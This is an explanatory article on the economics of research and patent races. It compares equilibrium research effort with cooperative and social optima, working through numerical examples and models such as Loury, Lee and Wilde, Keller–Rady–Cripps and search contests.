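# Research races: how equilibrium effort differs from the cooperative optimum

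## What the gap is and what it is measured against

A research race arises when several researchers, teams or firms pursue the same breakthrough and each decides alone how much effort to spend on it. They may be competing for a patent, scientific credit or a prize. Game theorists and economists of innovation compare the effort people choose in a race with the effort that would serve them best as a group. The two usually differ, and the difference is the effort gap. In some races people do too much research, and in others they do too little.

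Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, trace the gap to a difference between what society wants from research and what researchers want. Society needs the problem solved, no matter who solves it, but each researcher wants to be the one who succeeds, and would rather succeed alone than alongside a rival. They cite the biologist Peter Medawar, who thought that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, somebody else would almost certainly have found it soon, and that it would almost certainly have been Linus Pauling. If he was right, Watson and Crick brought the discovery forward by perhaps a few months or years, but received credit for all of it.

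### Equilibrium and two kinds of optimum

An externality is an effect of one person's decision on other people that is not part of that person's own costs and rewards. Externalities are common in research, and they are why self-interested choices can produce bad results overall. In an unpublished note on models of search, the economist Rasmusen credits Dale Mortensen (1982) with the point that efficiency usually requires taxing or subsidizing actions that change other people's opportunities.

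An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no researcher gains by deviating alone. It is a prediction of what self-interested people will do, and the outcome need not be good. A race can also have more than one equilibrium. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) gives the example of three linguists of unequal standing who could each pay a fixed cost to join the race to decode an ancient inscription. There are two equilibria. In each, the most eminent linguist and one of the two juniors join, and the other junior would lose by joining. The two entrants earn a total of 7 in either equilibrium. The eminent linguist working alone would have earned 11, because nobody in the example minds waiting and a second entrant only adds a second fixed cost.

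That figure of 11 is the payoff at the cooperative optimum, or first-best, which is the effort policy that maximises the sum of the researchers' own payoffs. It is the policy the competitors would choose if they merged into a single laboratory. The social optimum also counts the payoffs of everyone outside the race, such as consumers who buy the new product or people it harms. The two optima coincide only when the breakthrough's effect on outsiders is zero or too small to change the best policy. A claim that a race produces "too much" research is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which optimum it refers to.

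### Two researchers and one discovery

Suppose Ada and Ben decide at the same time whether to attempt a discovery worth 100. Each attempt costs 30 and has an independent 50% chance of success.

If one researcher tries, the pair can expect 50 at a cost of 30, a surplus of 20. If both try, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 75%, so they can expect 75 at a cost of 60, a surplus of 15. The second attempt adds 25 to the expected value and 30 to the cost, so the cooperative optimum is for only one researcher to try.

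Under winner-take-all, the first to succeed receives the whole prize, and if both succeed they split it evenly. If Ben enters, Ada has a one-in-four chance of succeeding alone, worth 25 to her, and a one-in-four chance of a tie, worth 12.5. She therefore expects 37.5, which is more than her cost of 30. If Ben stays out, she expects 50. Ada profits from entering whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben, so both enter.

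Suppose instead that the two always share the prize equally, even if only one of them tried. A lone researcher now expects only 25, half of 50, and will not spend 30 to get it. If Ben is already in, Ada still does better by staying out, because she expects 25 without spending anything, while joining would leave her with 37.5 less 30, or 7.5. Neither enters, so the pair misses out on the 20 they could have expected to gain if one of them had done the research.

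The table gives one researcher's expected payoff after costs under both rules, and under a compromise in which the winner receives 70 and the loser 30.

| Rule | Enters alone | Enters alongside the rival | Stays out while the rival enters | Equilibrium | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 20 | 7.5 | 0 | Both enter | 15 |
| Always shared equally | −5 | 7.5 | 25 | Neither enters | 0 |
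| 70 to the winner, 30 to the loser | 5 | 7.5 | 15 | One enters | 20 |

The costs, the odds and the value of the discovery are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how the money is divided, and that changes the sign of the gap.

Any winner's share between 60 and 85 has the same effect as the compromise. Below 60, a lone researcher cannot recover the cost, and above 85, the idle one does better by joining. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, reaches a similar conclusion in a much richer model, where winner-take-all and equal sharing are both inefficient and the contract that works guarantees the losers something, but not too much. The table does not show that Ada and Ben must agree on who enters, although each would rather be the one who stays out. If they cannot agree and each enters with the same probability, the only equilibrium has each entering 40% of the time.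 Sometimes neither tries and sometimes both do, so the expected joint surplus drops to 12, less than under winner-take-all.

"Equal sharing" has a second meaning in writing on contests. In an article on innovation contest design, Columbia Business School uses the term for a prize divided among all contestants who find a solution by a deadline. The difference matters because someone who never tried receives nothing under this version, so Ada and Ben would behave exactly as they do under winner-take-all with split ties.

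### The external effects at work

Of the 37.5 Ada expects to win if she joins Ben, 25 comes from cases where she succeeds and he fails, so the pair gains a discovery it would otherwise lack. The other 12.5 comes from ties, where she takes half of a prize that Ben would have had to himself. Economists call this business stealing, because her gain is his loss and the pair is no better off. An entry fee of 12.5 would cancel this gain. Ada would then expect to lose 5 by joining, which equals the pair's expected loss when she joins.

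Duplication is research that adds little because a rival is making, or has made, the same attempt. It occurs in the same ties as business stealing, since making a discovery a second time adds no value. Business stealing only transfers money between researchers, but it does harm because the prospect of that money draws them into duplication, which uses up time and equipment.

However, any single attempt may fail, so it generally makes sense to have several under way, as Dasgupta and Maskin stress. If the discovery were worth more than 120 to Ada and Ben, the additional 25% chance of success would cover the cost of a second attempt, and the cooperative optimum would be two researchers. So when two teams announce the same result, some of the apparent waste was reasonable insurance against failure.

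Research also produces information for others. Rivals learn from a success that the problem has a solution, which can be most of what they need. Dasgupta and Maskin quote two historians of the transistor, Braun and MacDonald, who judged that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built one merely from knowing that it was possible. Each failure makes the idea look less promising to everybody watching. Wu notes that researchers generally do too little when they can observe one another and nobody knows whether success is possible, because each can learn from the others' research instead. This is free-riding, which means doing less research because one benefits from others' research without paying or working for it. The benefit can also be money, as when Ada could collect half of Ben's prize without trying.

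The strength of a researcher's incentive to free-ride or to race depends on the loser's payoff, which is what the researcher receives when someone else makes the breakthrough. In the example it was 0 under winner-take-all, 50 under equal sharing and 30 under the compromise. In an industry it may be negative, for example when a rival's patent makes a firm's existing product obsolete.

### Counting the people outside the race

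So far the example has included only Ada and Ben. Suppose the discovery also gives consumers a benefit of 60, none of which goes to the researchers. Its full value is then 160. One attempt yields a surplus of 50 and two yield 60, so the social optimum is two researchers. Winner-take-all, which attracts one researcher too many by the cooperative standard, now attracts the right number. Suppose instead that the discovery causes outsiders harm worth 50. Even one attempt then yields a negative surplus, so the social optimum is no research, which is what equal sharing produces. The researchers' own payoffs are the same in all these cases, so their behaviour and the cooperative optimum do not change. A second researcher is socially worthwhile if the outside benefit exceeds 20, and no research is worthwhile if the outside harm exceeds 40.

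Papers differ in how they treat people outside the race. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the winner collects the invention's entire social value, which makes the cooperative and social optima the same and leaves rivalry between researchers as the only distortion. They list the more realistic case, in which the winner collects less, among several causes of inefficiency that they set aside. Bergstrom and colleagues separate the scientists' prize from society's benefit because scientists may win prestige for work of little use to anyone and may neglect problems of great social importance. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, uses a planner who maximises the firms' own payoffs. He finds that breakthroughs in a winner-take-all patent race come too early by this cooperative standard, but counting consumers could reverse that conclusion if they have a large enough stake in early discovery.

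A contest sponsor may care only about how much innovation the contest produces, and not about either optimum. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017), in *Contests for Experimentation*, look for the combination of prize-sharing and disclosure rules that produces the most innovation. By that measure, the best outcome in Ada and Ben's race is for both to enter, because this gives a 75% chance of discovery. The 60 they spend between them is not counted.

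### Putting time into the problem

The example so far ignores time. If Ada could try first and Ben only after she had failed, the pair would expect a surplus of 30, higher than any in the table, because Ben would not spend his 30 if Ada succeeded. But in most real races waiting reduces the surplus, and two quantities describe by how much.

The arrival rate is the chance per unit of time that current research produces a breakthrough. At an arrival rate of 0.2 a year, a researcher has roughly a 2% chance of success in any tenth of a year and waits five years on average. Two such researchers working independently have a combined rate of 0.4 a year and wait two and a half years on average for the first breakthrough. Bergstrom and colleagues set each scientist's arrival rate equal to that scientist's resources divided by the difficulty of the problem.

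The discount rate is the rate at which a payoff's present value falls with delay. With a discount rate *r*, a payoff *V* that arrives after *t* years is worth *V*e^(−*rt*) today. At 5% a year, a payoff of 100 in ten years is worth about 61 today.

A prize of 100 that arrives at rate *λ* and is discounted at rate *r* has an expected present value of 100 × *λ*/(*λ* + *r*). With the figures above, that is 80 for one researcher and about 89 for two. The second researcher brings the discovery forward by two and a half years on average, which gains the group about 9 before costs. Under winner-take-all, the same researcher has an even chance at the prize and so expects about 44. If the entry cost is between 9 and 44, the second researcher joins even though the group would do better without them. Whitmeyer explains the gap in the same way, with firms valuing the full prize and the planner valuing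 only the acceleration over what rivals would have achieved anyway.

In a model that runs over time, a strategy is a rule for how much to work in every situation that might arise. Many models cover only Markov perfect equilibria, in which strategies depend only on the current state. The state is usually the players' shared belief that success is possible, which falls as failures accumulate.

### Four ways to measure the gap

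Once a benchmark is fixed, the distance between it and the equilibrium still has several possible measures:

- Effort at a given moment, such as the number of researchers at work or the hours they put in.
- Total research before giving up. Models with an uncertain prospect often express this as a stopping belief, the probability that success is possible at which researchers give up. A lower stopping belief means more research in total, and Wu compares equilibria with the cooperative optimum in this way.
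- The expected date of the breakthrough. If the breakthrough may never come, the average date is infinite, so Whitmeyer compares the chance of success by each date instead.
- The joint payoff lost, which is the surplus at the optimum less the surplus in equilibrium.

These measures can rank the same cases differently. For Ada and Ben, winner-take-all leads to one researcher more than the cooperative optimum and equal sharing leads to one fewer, so the gap in researchers is the same size. But joint payoff is 5 below the optimum under winner-take-all and 20 below it under equal sharing.

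The total amount of research also does not determine its speed. A discovery might require ten researcher-years of work from a team of two. If both work full time, they finish in five years, and a prize of 100 is worth about 78 at the start. If both work half time, they do the same total research but finish in ten years, and the prize is worth about 61 at the start.

The same distinction between the amount of research and its speed appears in formal models. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) describes equilibria in which players take turns at the research, switching roles infinitely often. They acquire nearly the efficient amount of information, but at an inefficient rate. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) studies two players with unequal research technologies. It finds that every Markov perfect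 equilibrium involves the same amount of experimentation, but the expected speed of learning the answer varies across equilibria. Measuring only total research would miss this difference, which matters to players who discount the future.

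## Models of races in which success is known to be possible

Around 1980, economists built several models of patent races in which every firm knows that the invention is possible and only its date is uncertain. A firm's research spending determines its arrival rate, the probability per unit of time that it makes the invention. Firms learn nothing from a year without success, and a firm that has been trying for ten years is no closer to the invention than one that has just started.

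These models grew out of an old argument about competition. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, contrasts Adam Smith's case for many competing firms with Joseph Schumpeter's view that firms innovate because they hope for a temporary monopoly. If Schumpeter was right, adding competitors might not help, and Loury asked how many firms would be best.

### Paying up front

In Loury's model, each of *n* identical firms makes a single payment *x* at the start. The payment buys an arrival rate *h*(*x*) that lasts until the race ends. The race is winner-take-all, with a prize worth *W*. If a firm's rivals have a combined arrival rate of *a* and the discount rate is *r*, the firm expects a payoff of

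*W* × *h*(*x*) / (*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *x*.

A new rival raises *a*, which makes the firm less likely to win. It doesn't change the firm's costs, because the firm pays *x* up front and loses all of it even if a rival succeeds on the second day. A little extra speed can matter more to a firm whose rivals are fast, which encourages investment, but this effect is the stronger one only for a firm that is faster than all its rivals combined. When there are two or more firms and they are identical, none is that fast, so each invests less when another joins.

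Suppose that the prize is 1, the discount rate is 0.1 a year, and an arrival rate of *k* costs *k*²/2 up front. Two firms would each choose a rate of about 0.50, and three would each choose about 0.46. With the third firm, the combined rate rises from 1.00 to 1.39, and the expected wait falls from twelve months to about nine. Loury shows that, under a mild stability condition, adding firms generally reduces each firm's effort but shortens the expected wait for the invention.

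Loury also finds that business stealing makes firms invest too much. He assumes that the invention's private and social values are equal, so his benchmark is the cooperative optimum. Business stealing also attracts too many firms. If research has diminishing returns from the first dollar, expected profits fall toward zero but never reach it, so entry has no limit. If research has increasing returns at a small scale, entry stops at a finite number of firms, but that number is still too high, and each firm's laboratory is smaller than its most efficient size.

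### Paying as the race runs

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption. In their model, a firm pays *x* per unit of time until somebody wins, in addition to a fixed cost at the start. Leaving out the fixed cost, its expected payoff is

(*W* × *h*(*x*) − *x*) / (*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*).

A new rival still makes the firm less likely to win, but it also shortens the race and so reduces what the firm expects to spend. Waiting becomes less attractive too, because if the firm fails this year, the race is more likely to be over by next year. Success now is therefore worth more to the firm, while extra effort costs the same as before, so each firm invests more when another joins. If firms in the example pay *k*²/2 every year instead of once, two firms each choose a rate of about 0.70 and three each choose about 0.81.

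The new assumption also reverses Loury's finding about the size of laboratories. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm can break even only by operating above the scale that Loury found firms could not reach. His conclusions that firms invest too much and that too many enter hold regardless of when firms pay.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, attributes the disagreement to the timing of costs and prefers Lee and Wilde's version, because a real firm can stop spending once a rival has the patent. That seems right for salaries and materials, but less convincing for a specialised plant with no other use. The effect of an extra rival may therefore depend on how much of its budget a firm could still save after losing.

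Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, study the speed of research, the number of separate laboratories and the amount of risk that firms take. They find that competition to make an invention increases innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum, whereas competition in selling the existing product reduces it. They also find that firms in a race may do research too fast while choosing projects with too little risk.

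### Rewards for imitators

Reinganum drops the winner-take-all assumption, giving one payoff to the innovator and another to each imitator, who can copy the invention immediately and at no cost. Firms in her model put in more effort if the innovator's payoff rises and less if the imitator's payoff rises.

Some research continues when the two payoffs are equal, even though every firm would prefer to copy, because a firm that waits may find that nobody else has succeeded by the date when all the firms give up.

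Reinganum agrees with Lee and Wilde that under perfect patent protection, more rivals make each firm work harder, but imitation can reverse this effect. In her example, the firms share the market after the invention, and each earns 4/(*n* + 1)² of what a monopolist would have earned, which is 44% with two firms and 25% with three. Adding a third firm makes success less valuable, and each firm does less research.

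Effort in Reinganum's model rises as the final date approaches. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, shows that it does so because the model has a final date and discounts costs but not rewards. If there is no final date and both costs and rewards are discounted, effort stays constant for as long as the race lasts, which makes the effort gap much easier to calculate.

### Deriving the gap

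Suppose *n* researchers each choose an arrival rate *k*, at a running cost of *k*²/2 per year. When someone succeeds, that person receives *W* and each of the others receives *L*, the loser's payoff. Let *u* be the value to one researcher of still being in the race, before anyone has succeeded. Nothing changes until the breakthrough, so *u* is constant. It satisfies

*ru* = *k*(*W* − *u*) + (*n* − 1)*k*′(*L* − *u*) − *k*²/2,

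where *k*′ is the arrival rate of each rival. The left side is the return the researcher would need on an asset worth *u*. The right side is what being in the race yields. At rate *k* the researcher succeeds, gaining *W* and giving up *u*. At rate (*n* − 1)*k*′ a rival succeeds, and the researcher gets *L* in place of *u*. The last term is the running cost.

The researcher controls only *k*. Raising it by a small amount brings in *W* − *u* per unit and costs *k* per unit, so the best choice is

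*k* = *W* − *u*.

The group would do a different sum. When one researcher speeds up, each of the other *n* − 1 becomes more likely to exchange *u* for *L*. Counting them as well, the benefit of extra effort is

(*W* − *u*) + (*n* − 1)(*L* − *u*).

The researcher ignores the second part when choosing effort. If *L* is less than *u*, that part is negative because a breakthrough hurts the others, so equilibrium effort is too high. If *L* is greater than *u*, a breakthrough benefits the others, so effort is too low. If the two are equal, the researcher's own incentives produce the cooperative optimum.

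Doraszelski proves this for two firms and a wider class of cost functions. With the quadratic cost used here, it holds for any number of researchers, because their joint payoff rises to a single peak and then falls as their common effort increases.

How researchers respond to one another also depends on whether *L* is below or above *u*. When *L* is below *u*, a faster rival reduces the value of still being in the race. This raises *W* − *u*, so the researcher speeds up too, as in Lee and Wilde's model. When *L* is above *u*, a faster rival makes waiting more attractive, and the researcher slows down. Doraszelski calls the first case a preemption game and the second a waiting game. The same race can be either, depending on how well a patent protects the winner.

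### The gap in numbers

Take two researchers, a discount rate of 0.1 a year and a prize of 1 in total, so that *W* + *L* = 1.

Under winner-take-all, *W* is 1 and *L* is 0. Substituting *u* = 1 − *k* into the equation for *u* gives 1.5*k*² − 0.9*k* − 0.1 = 0, so *k* is about 0.70 and *u* is about 0.30. The loser's payoff of 0 is below 0.30, so effort is too high.

If the two researchers always share the prize equally, *W* and *L* are both 0.5. The equation becomes 1.5*k*² + 0.1*k* − 0.05 = 0, so *k* is about 0.15 and *u* is about 0.35. Effort is too low because a researcher would rather lose today and collect 0.5 than continue the race.

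The cooperative optimum maximises the pair's joint value *J*, which satisfies 0.1*J* = 2*k*(1 − *J*) − *k*², where *k* is each researcher's arrival rate. The best choice is *k* = 1 − *J*, which gives *k*² + 0.1*k* − 0.1 = 0, so *k* is about 0.27 and *J* is about 0.73.

For the researchers to choose an effort of 0.27 voluntarily, the loser's payoff must equal the value of staying in the race, which at that effort is half of 0.73, or 0.365. The winner receives the remaining 0.635. This split corresponds to the 70–30 compromise for Ada and Ben, and to Wu's contract.

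| Rule | Arrival rate of each researcher | Expected wait in years | Joint research cost | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Equal split | 0.15 | 3.28 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| 0.635 to the winner, 0.365 to the loser | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

The costs and payoffs in the table are expected present values. Under winner-take-all, the breakthrough comes a little over a year earlier than at the optimum, and the researchers spend almost three times as much.

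The pair loses much less under equal sharing than under winner-take-all. The reverse was true for Ada and Ben, because neither made an attempt under equal sharing. Here the researchers can slow down without stopping, so the breakthrough still comes, and at a discount rate of 0.1 a delay of about seventeen months does not reduce its value very much. The size of the gap and the split that removes it depend on the discount rate, the prize and the number of researchers.

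Instead of dividing the prize differently, whoever sets the rewards could pay the winner about 0.37, pay the loser nothing and keep the rest. Each researcher would again choose an arrival rate of 0.27, but would expect to gain only 0.10 from the race rather than 0.365.

Doraszelski gives a similar example, in which the discovery is worth 0.23. Many pairs of rewards produce the optimal effort, and each firm's expected value ranges from 0.027 to 0.146 across them, compared with 0.064 under plain winner-take-all. A planner can therefore correct the firms' effort and separately decide how well off to make them. However, the most generous pairs add up to more than the discovery is worth, so somebody else would have to pay the difference.

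### When outsiders gain

As with Ada and Ben, a benefit to outsiders raises the social optimum without changing what the researchers do.

Let *S* be the value of the breakthrough to everyone, including the researchers' prize of 1. The calculation for the cooperative optimum carries over with *S* in place of 1, and the best arrival rate for each researcher satisfies

*S* = *k* + *k*²/0.1.

At the winner-take-all rate of about 0.696, this gives *S* ≈ 5.54. The race is too fast for society if the breakthrough is worth less than about 5.5 times the prize, and too slow if it is worth more. A breakthrough worth twice the prize would justify a rate of only 0.40.

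This threshold is surprisingly high compared with Ada and Ben's race, which reached the right number of researchers with an outside benefit of just 60 on a prize of 100. In their race, the discovery never happened if the attempts failed, so a second attempt could save its entire value. In the patent race, slower effort only postpones the breakthrough. Society loses about a tenth of the value from a year's delay, whereas a slow researcher risks losing the whole prize to a rival. The value to outsiders therefore has to be large before society gains as much from speed as the competitors do.

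Equal sharing requires the opposite correction. Its rate of 0.15 would be socially optimal only if *S* were about 0.38, that is, if the breakthrough harmed outsiders by about 0.62.

Doraszelski argues that social value may be above or below the firms' own rewards. It may be higher because consumers benefit from new products and other firms learn from the research. He cites case studies by Mansfield and colleagues of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median rate of return was 56% for society and 25% for the innovating firms. Social value may be lower because firms sometimes surround an invention with extra patents to block substitutes and improvements, and large patent portfolios can keep new firms out of an industry. The Mansfield figures suggest that outsiders usually gain, but they are returns on money invested, so they do not show whether a typical invention is worth more than 5.5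 times its prize.

### Letting firms choose any timetable

Real firms have more choices than a constant arrival rate allows. For example, a firm might prefer a safe project that will probably succeed in five years to a gamble that will either succeed next year or never. Whitmeyer lets each firm choose any probability distribution over breakthrough dates, including some probability that it never succeeds. He proves that in a symmetric equilibrium, each firm's chance of having succeeded by any given date is at least as high as a planner would choose (breakthroughs come "stochastically earlier"). Its chance of ever succeeding is therefore also at least as high.

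The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- There are two or more identical firms, and the race is winner-take-all. The prize is 1, and all firms discount it at the same rate.
- Costs are convex, and they depend on the chance of success by each deadline. Roughly, the more likely a firm already is to meet a deadline, the more it costs to raise that chance further.
- Immediate discovery is so expensive that no firm would aim for it.
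- The planner maximises the firms' own payoffs and has to give every firm the same distribution.

An early date is always worth more to a firm than to the planner, because the firm values the full prize and the planner values only the acceleration. Convex costs limit how early a date the firm chooses, since each acceleration makes the next one more expensive.

So the tendency to rush does not depend on constant arrival rates. But the theorem does not cover races in which losers are paid, and equal sharing shows how much such payments can matter. Each firm bears the cost of its chosen distribution whoever wins, which is closer to Loury's up-front payment than to Lee and Wilde's running cost. A planner who could give firms different tasks might do better than the one in the theorem, just as Ada and Ben would do better if only one of them tried.

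### Search contests

In some races, the best result wins instead of the first. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, study players who pay for random draws, such as prototypes, without seeing each other's draws. Each player stops when they have a draw they are willing to submit, and the best submission wins a fixed prize.

Suppose that the prize is 100, each draw costs 2, and players can draw as often as they like. In the symmetric equilibrium, all *N* players use the same cutoff for an acceptable draw. A draw exactly at the cutoff would lose to every other submission, so it is worth nothing. Players are indifferent between submitting that draw and continuing, so continuing must also be worth nothing, net of its cost. An acceptable draw has a 1/*N* chance of winning, so the probability of getting one, multiplied by 100/*N*, must equal the cost of 2. With two players, each holds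 out for a draw in the top 4%, which takes 25 draws on average and costs 50. With five players, each accepts a draw in the top 10%, which takes 10 draws on average and costs 20.

In both cases total spending is 100, the entire prize, and the players expect no profit. As a group they would do best with a single draw costing 2, because the prize is the same however good the winning entry is. Ozdenoren and Erkurt instead consider a planner who values the quality of the winning entry and chooses both the prize and the number of players. With unlimited draws, the best number of players is two, whatever the distribution of quality.

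At this prize and cost, players take 50 draws in total on average, however many of them there are. With two players, the winning entry is on average at about the 98.7th percentile of possible draws. With fifty players, each takes one draw and submits it, and the average falls to about the 98.0th. Two players do better because they can stop after a good draw and continue after a bad one. Nothing stops more players from entering until there are fifty, so Ozdenoren and Erkurt conclude that free entry leads to too much parallel search. This agrees with Loury on entry, although players here compete on quality instead of speed.

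Limiting the number of draws lets players keep some profit, and when draws are cheap, an extra rival makes each player more selective. Taylor (1995) claimed that extra rivals always make players less selective, which Ozdenoren and Erkurt trace to a term missing from his derivation. Larger fields can also become worthwhile if quality has a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare draws are enormously better than the rest, because no single player can search long enough to have a good chance of finding one. Ozdenoren and Erkurt compare this with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded many COVID-19 vaccine candidates in parallel under severe time pressure.

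### When one competitor is visibly ahead

In the patent-race models above, a firm's past research does not affect its current chance of success, so no firm can take the lead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argue in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is not really a race. They let experience raise a firm's chance of success at any given moment and ask what happens when one firm starts slightly earlier.

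Suppose that research would be profitable for one firm, but that two firms would both lose money if they continued until one of them succeeded. Even a tiny head start then makes the later firm drop out at once, although with luck it might have made the discovery first. If both stayed in, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. The follower could then expect only losses and would quit. Since it can foresee this, it has no reason to spend anything beforehand.

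Competition returns if the follower can overtake the leader. This can happen when research has several stages and a lucky firm may finish one early, or when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. In one example with delayed information, a firm can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than double the cost. If two firms are level near the finish, both take two steps. A firm that is one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps to catch up, and the leader varies its pace because it cannot tell which the follower will do. A firm two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to the pace of a monopolist.

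The two firms would also choose that slower pace if they merged, so the excess effort in this example occurs while they are close together. A more valuable patent prolongs that phase. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the extra competition is wasteful unless the earlier discovery is worth enough to cover the cost of the extra effort.

In some models, the leader works harder than the follower. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds this in races with random progress, where effort also rises as the distance between the competitors shrinks. *Technology Ladders and R&D in Dynamic Cournot Markets* models firms that sell competing products while they do research, and market leaders again tend to invest more. A follower in this model may keep investing even when it is too uncompetitive to produce anything, because it has a chance of becoming a monopolist later.

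## Models in which nobody knows whether success is possible

Unlike the firms in a patent race, many researchers don't know whether success is possible. The drug they are testing may do nothing, or the rock they are drilling may hold no oil. They can learn from one another's failures without paying for them, so they tend to do too little research rather than too much.

### A project that may be worthless

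Economists usually model this uncertainty with a two-armed bandit, in which a player divides time between a safe arm with a known payoff and a risky arm that may never pay. In the model of Keller and colleagues, *N* researchers share the same risky project, which is either sound for all of them or worthless for all. Safe work pays *s* a year. If the project is sound, a researcher who works on it full time receives lump sums at random times, at an arrival rate *λ*, and earns an average of *g* a year, which is more than *s*. A worthless project pays nothing.

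Every researcher sees the others' efforts and results, so all of them hold the same belief *p* that the project is sound. The first success proves that it is, and they all then work on it permanently. In Keller and colleagues' example, health authorities each decide how many patients should receive a new drug and learn from one another's results. One researcher's success takes nothing away from the others, so there is no business stealing. The next section covers models in which success is worth more to the winner than to the losers.

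Suppose that safe work pays 1 a year, a sound project pays 2, the arrival rate is 0.2 and the discount rate is 0.1. There are 100 projects, 50 of them sound, with one researcher on each. After a year about nine have succeeded, and 41 of the remaining 91 are sound. The probability that a project without a success is sound has therefore dropped from 50% to 45%.

The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If the equivalent of *K* full-time researchers work for a short time *dt*, a sound project yields no success with probability 1 − *Kλ dt*, and a worthless one yields none for certain. After a failure the belief is

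*p*(1 − *Kλ dt*) / (1 − *pKλ dt*),

which means that it falls at the rate *Kλp*(1 − *p*). Over longer periods it is easier to use the odds against the project, (1 − *p*)/*p*. After *T* researcher-years without success, these are e^(*λT*) times what they were at the start. Only the total matters, so ten people working for one year and one person working for ten years lower the belief equally.

### When to give up

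A researcher on the risky project gives up an income of *s* a year and expects to earn *gp*, so research costs *s* − *gp* a year. In the example, this cost is zero when the researcher believes the project has a 50% chance of being sound. Below 50%, the researcher gives up expected income for the chance to learn that the project is sound.

Consider a lone researcher deciding whether to try for one more moment. Success arrives at rate *λp* and raises income from *s* to *g* forever, which is worth (*g* − *s*)/*r* at a discount rate *r*. The researcher should give up when the expected gain no longer covers the cost, and the two are equal when

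*s* − *gp* = *λp*(*g* − *s*)/*r*.

Solving for *p* gives the lone researcher's stopping belief:

*p*₁ = *rs* / (*rg* + *λ*(*g* − *s*)).

For *N* researchers who cooperate, the same success raises *N* incomes. The right side of the first equation is multiplied by *N*, and the stopping belief becomes

*p*ₙ = *rs* / (*rg* + *Nλ*(*g* − *s*)).

In the example, a lone researcher stops when the believed probability that success is possible falls to 25%, while two cooperating researchers continue until it falls to about 17%. At 20%, a year of research costs 0.6 and brings an expected gain of 0.4 to the person doing it and another 0.4 to the colleague. The combined gain exceeds the cost, so the pair should continue, but neither has a reason to do so alone.

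The cooperative optimum is for everyone to work full time until the belief falls to *p*ₙ and then stop completely. Keller and colleagues prove that no Markov perfect equilibrium achieves this. In the symmetric equilibrium, research continues only until the belief falls to *p*₁, where a lone researcher would stop, however many researchers there are. This is because the last person still working gains nothing from having colleagues. If that person succeeds, they know the project is sound and need no more information. If they fail, everyone has stopped, so no information will come from the others.

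### Why research slows down first

Research also proceeds too slowly before it stops. At a 40% belief that success is possible, a lone researcher in the example would research full time. If a colleague is researching full time, the researcher does better to do safe work and wait for the colleague's results. They can't both wait, because then no results would come. In the symmetric equilibrium, each researches part time, just enough to leave the other indifferent between researching and waiting.

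If *u* is the value of a researcher's position, expressed as a constant yearly income, indifference requires the colleagues' combined effort to equal

(*u* − *s*) / (*s* − *gp*).

As the belief that success is possible falls, research becomes more costly and the researcher's position less valuable, so effort falls quickly. In the two-person example, each researcher works full time at beliefs above about 43%. Effort drops to 46% of full time at a belief of 40%, 15% at 35% and 3% at 30%.

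If a pair in equilibrium starts with a 50% belief that success is possible, they work full time for about eight months, and their belief then takes more than eleven more years to fall to 30%. A cooperating pair's belief falls to 30% in about two years, and they abandon the project after four. The pair in equilibrium never quite abandons it, because their belief approaches 25% without reaching it.

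The table compares the policies for a starting belief of 50%. The last column is in units of constant yearly income, so safe work alone is worth 1.

| Policy | Stopping belief | Researcher-years without success before stopping | Chance of missing a sound project | Value per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher alone | 25% | 5.5 | 33% | 1.19 |
| Two in the symmetric equilibrium | 25% (approached) | 5.5 | 33% | 1.22 |
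| Two who cooperate | 17% | 8.0 | 20% | 1.27 |

Having a colleague still helps in equilibrium, but the pair gets only about four-fifths of the gain over safe work that cooperation would bring.

Researchers can do better than in the symmetric equilibrium by taking turns. In the equilibria where they switch between full-time research and safe work a finite number of times, they do the same total research but finish it sooner, and sooner still if they share the work more evenly. Two equally able researchers must swap roles at least once. Keller and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their paper that the researcher who must do the last part of the research is in no hurry to reach it, while the other, who will free-ride during that part, is willing to work beforehand to bring it closer.

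The equilibria with infinitely many switches get past *p*₁ because no researcher has a last turn. The turns become shorter and shorter. If a researcher skips one, the belief stays too high for the next person's turn to begin, which punishes skipping without any explicit threat.

Researchers still stop too early when their abilities differ. Das and colleagues find that research ends when the belief that success is possible falls to the level at which the stronger researcher would stop if working alone. The weaker one stops before then and free-rides on the stronger one's remaining work. In one of their examples, the weaker researcher's arrival rate is 90% of the stronger one's. The weaker one stops at a belief of 49% instead of the optimal 41%, and the stronger one at 35% instead of 29%.

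### The encouragement effect

Having colleagues can also lead a researcher to do more research. Bolton and Harris (1999) studied a bandit whose risky arm pays a noisy income, so that small pieces of good and bad news arrive continually. In their equilibrium, research continues at beliefs where a lone researcher would stop. A researcher who continues may find mildly good news, which persuades the others to do more research, and their results then help the first researcher. Bolton and Harris called this the encouragement effect.

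Keller and colleagues point out that the encouragement effect arises only if research today makes others more likely to do research later, and that later research is useful to whoever did the earlier research. Both conditions can't hold when a single success settles whether success is possible, because only a success can persuade the others, and after a success there is nothing left to learn.

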